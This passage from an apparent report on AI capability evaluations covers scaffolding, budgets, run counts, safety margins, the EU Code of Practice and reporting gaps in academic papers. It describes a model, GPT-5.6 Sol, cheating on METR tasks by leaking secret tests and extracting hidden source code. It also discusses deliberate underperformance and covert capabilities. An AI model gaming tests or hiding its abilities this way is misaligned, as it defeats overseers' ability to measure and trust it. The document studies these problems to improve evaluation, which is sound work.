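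### Comparing models or bounding one

When all models use the same minimal scaffold, differences in engineering skill can't explain why one model beat another. The scaffold also takes few resources, and other researchers can reproduce it when the next model comes out. Without a common set-up, uneven tuning can easily skew a ranking. Starace notes that in its original time-horizon study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter work for the rest. This is acceptable if each score is treated only as a lower bound on that model's ability, as it is in the study. But a ranking based on those scores partly reflects how much tuning each model received.

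A shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others, so ARC Prize also reports scores with each developer's own memory features.

For dangerous capabilities, METR's 2024 guidelines give three reasons to go well beyond the minimum. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one with public weights, can fine-tune it. Users of a popular model will try far more prompts than any evaluator can. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability, which an evaluator is more likely to detect by actively trying to elicit that ability.

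Strong elicitation takes a lot of effort, and the result depends on who did it. If one team gets 60% from its model after a month of work and another gets 50% from a different model after a week, we can't tell which model is better. Treating a score from minimal scaffolding as evidence of safety is more dangerous than making that comparison, because the model may be able to do much more with stronger elicitation.

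Safety claims about current models depend heavily on how well evaluations elicit the models' capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, a large elicitation gap would undermine the main reason for thinking the models safe. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check for such a gap by testing the models.

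### Choices that change the score

The table shows how each choice differs between the two purposes. It is a starting point rather than an agreed standard.

| Choice | To compare models | To claim that a model can't do something |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One short prompt, fixed in advance | The best of several, chosen separately for each model |
| Memory | One rule for all models | Whatever loses the least information, including the model's earlier reasoning |
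| Tools | The same general tools | Any tools that a realistic user could add |
| Budget | Equal for all models | Increased until more no longer helps |
| Runs | The same number for each model, averaged | Enough to rule out a success rate that would matter |
| Partial credit | Useful when most models fail the whole task | Useful as a warning that a model is getting close |

Even a minimal prompt should state the goal, the scoring rule, the budget and whether anyone will answer questions. METR's guidelines also allow facts that would help on any task, such as the date, how the tools work and what language models are generally good at. A fact that helps on only one task is a hint, and if a model fails because it lacked that hint, METR counts the failure as real.

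METR's example protocol for testing autonomy recommends a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a task takes four hours and a suitable person earns $50 an hour, the agent should get at least $400 of computation. This is a sensible minimum for a safety test, since an attacker would willingly pay that much. When comparing models, equal budgets matter more, and the evaluator has to say whether that means equal money, tokens or time, because models differ in price and speed.

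The protocol also has a rule for the number of runs. If a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model is below some threshold, the evaluator runs every task once and calculates a confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either runs all the tasks again or treats the model as above the threshold. An evaluator who checks after each round has several chances to stop on an unusually low result, so the calculation must correct for this.

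Partial credit can come from steps within a task or from a series of tasks of increasing length. METR's protocol takes the second approach. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person (1 to 4 minutes, 4 to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and so on, with each level about four times as long as the last). The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages, and converts the total to hours:

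```
L = sum of the success rates at all levels
H = 4^L / 60
```

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and none at the last two. These rates add up to 3.34, which gives a score of 1.7 hours. In another example, an agent with success rates of 100%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% scores 2.8 hours. The scores are fairly close, but the second agent completes a fifth of the tasks that take a person 64 to 256 hours. Someone worried about a single successful attack should care much more about that 20% success rate than about the overall score. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate at each level as well as the total.

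### Developing on some tasks and testing on others

An evaluator who improves a scaffold on the same tasks that produce the final score will partly be fitting the scaffold to those tasks. METR's guidelines avoid this by separating development from testing, and use its classes of failure to decide what the evaluator may still correct in the final test:

1. Run the agent on the development tasks and identify the most important causes of failure.
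2. Fix the spurious failures, and try to reduce the others with training or a better scaffold that isn't tailored to these tasks.
3. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure. It is also acceptable to stop after dealing with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the agent on the test tasks. Correct any spurious failures, and any other type that the evaluator decided during development to correct.
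5. Write down why each remaining run failed, so that an outsider can check the explanation against the transcript.

The third step is a stopping rule for elicitation. It limits the work, but completing it doesn't prove that little ability remains hidden. The protocol's own, more demanding test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Asking another team to try is one way to find out, and METR recommends doing so afterwards if possible.

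METR lists several warning signs. Success should be near 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, while occasional successes on extremely hard tasks suggest that a lucky guess can solve them. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the scaffold fits the development tasks too closely. If excluding or repeating faulty runs significantly lowers the score, METR treats this as evidence of gaming, since a developer who wants to appear safe benefits from a low score.

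The guidelines also recommend running a well-understood reference model through the whole procedure. If it scores far below its usual level, something in the set-up is probably broken. METR also suggests testing a password-locked model, which would give the evaluator a rough detection rate for one kind of hidden ability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* standardises how to test whether a particular prompt, tool or scaffold helps. Researchers first choose a suitable baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a pilot study. They keep test material out of development, look for egregious failures, and work through the prompting techniques that might improve the result. They also record techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

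Those negative records also help readers identify methods that nobody has tried. Readers can do this with a list of eight methods that failed, but they have no way to assess a report that says only "We tried hard to elicit this ability."

Committing to a plan in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis later. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations this way. Starace's comparison of scaffolds shows why the report should also list departures from the plan. Some runs failed because they exceeded the context window, so Starace repeated them with a new rule that deleted the oldest tool results at 200,000 tokens. Runs that had already finished used the old rule. The change was reasonable, and reporting it lets readers judge whether it affected the comparison.

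### A margin for later elicitation

Even a careful test measures what evaluators achieved by a certain date. People may use the model for another year, with better scaffolds and more practice. METR's protocol therefore adjusts the measured score for further elicitation and training that might plausibly happen before the next test, then compares the result with the safety threshold.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers. A model's measured time horizon is 2 hours, with a confidence interval that extends to 3. Earlier models improved by a factor of 2 when engineers spent six months on their scaffolds, and the developer plans some extra training that should add a factor of 1.5. The adjusted horizon is then:

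```
3 hours x 2 x 1.5 = 9 hours
```

If the threshold is 8 hours, the developer should treat the model as having crossed it, even though the measured value is 2 hours. Multiplying the factors assumes that the two improvements don't overlap. If extra training teaches the model to do what the better scaffold did for it, the 9-hour estimate is too high.

The factor for elicitation is the hardest to estimate. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, and the gain can easily be larger on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and coding tools raised it much further. Scaffolds now make little difference to strong models on coding tasks, so a margin based on those tasks would have been far too small for these games.

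METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe their margin is sufficient. It also suggests later comparing the projection with what the model actually did. Over time, these checks would show how wrong earlier margins were, so evaluators could rely less on guesswork when setting new ones.

In its protocol, METR suggested a one-hour horizon as a threshold, which it considered very conservative. It thought a model below that threshold was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in training. Leading models passed the threshold long ago, so it no longer offers reassurance about them.

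### How cheating can decide the result

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its plain loop. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

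| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

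A run in which the model cheated, like one in which it refused, is weak evidence about whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it can make an upper bound on dangerous capability too low, because a model that always cheats would look incapable. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided, though breaking into a hidden test suite also takes some skill, and that skill may be what matters for some threats.

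Closing the loophole and running the task again would be better. METR believes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might also help. If neither is possible, the report should give all three estimates, as METR's did.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is reasonable, and it was important to disclose the basis, because a reader might otherwise have assumed that the 11.3-hour figure supported the conclusion.

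The test of Claude Mythos 5 that month had a different problem, a shortage of hard tasks. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR reported that these tasks could not provide an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It did see the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

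METR stated that conclusion with unusual care, specifying the kind of work, how long the projects last, how reliable the model would have to be and how sure METR was. It added that a more confident judgement would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Finding suitable tasks has apparently not become easier since. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

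### What the European Union and companies expect

The European Union sets out the most explicit official expectations in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers companies whose general-purpose AI models pose systemic risks. Signatories accept that they will often have to assess those risks with methods that are at least state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

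According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix applies this to elicitation by requiring methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The elicitation must match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The examples include changes to computing budgets, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

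A low score in a minimal scaffold would rarely meet this standard for a leading model. Testing what a skilled attacker could do might require fine-tuning and weeks of work on a scaffold, while testing expected use might require only the company's own product. A company that ran only the second test would learn little about the first question.

The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). But the Act's obligations are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

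Company practice is uneven. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025 and found, for example, reports of flexible token limits in hacking tests and of five attempts per question in some weapons-related tests. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex scaffold, access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safety restrictions. All three make elicitation easier for an outsider. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and it says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

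Anthropic's argument about misalignment also depends on elicitation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Outside reviewers had more access when assessing a separate risk, the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Careful readers of much the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is another reason for a wide margin.

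### What published papers leave out

Academic researchers, not safety institutes, publish most evaluations of language models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated models on subjects such as medicine, law and coding, and could analyse the full text of 4,766. They used a language model to extract the details and checked a sample by hand.

The best model in each paper scored a median of 10.45 points below the leading model at the time of the test, on an index of general capability where GPT-5 scores 150. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

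The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the researchers ran their tests, so the audit usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

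*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf et al., 2026) measured the delay between the release of the newest model tested in a medical paper and the paper's publication. The average delay rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months in 2026.

A paper can test an old model as long as it limits its conclusion to that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts framed their conclusions as being about AI in general. Papers also often left out settings that readers need to interpret a failure. Among full texts about models that can reason at length, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Among those about models that can use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had access to them. About 1% reported every setting that applied.

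These omissions can compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance and the losses multiply, only 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor give an illustrative decline of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, from 80.8% to 9.9%. They estimated six of the nine steps indirectly, and the three with direct measurements also involve a change of model. The losses may also overlap, since a strong model can make up for a missing planning step.

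The audit found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used especially outdated models. Their models were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those in papers with positive conclusions, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so the audit doesn't show how many negative conclusions were wrong.

### A reporting checklist

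Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. The shorter list below combines the settings they emphasise with METR's recommendations, and concentrates on what a reader needs to interpret a failure:

- **Purpose:** whether the result is meant to compare models or to limit what one can do.
- **Model:** the exact version, the date of the test, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings.
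- **Set-up:** the full prompt, the tools, the scaffold's code and what it removes from the context.
- **Budget:** the limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and how much the agent used.
- **Runs:** the number per task, the spread of results and the rule for partial credit.
- **Elicitation:** what the evaluators tried, on which tasks, for how long, and why they stopped.
- **Failures:** the apparent cause of each, with transcripts if they are safe to publish.
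- **Exclusions:** every run that the evaluators repeated, repaired or left out, and the score under other treatments of cheating.
- **Margin:** the allowance for later elicitation and the evidence for its size.

Suppose the evaluator of the faulty library program had repeated the last version of the test 60 times without a success. The report could state the result like this:

> In 60 runs at high reasoning effort in December 2026, Model A never found the date fault in our library program. In each run, it had the whole program in its context, a command line and 50 steps. Its success rate in this set-up is therefore probably below 5%. Three other prompts did not help. We did not try fine-tuning or a larger budget, and the model may be able to find the fault with either.
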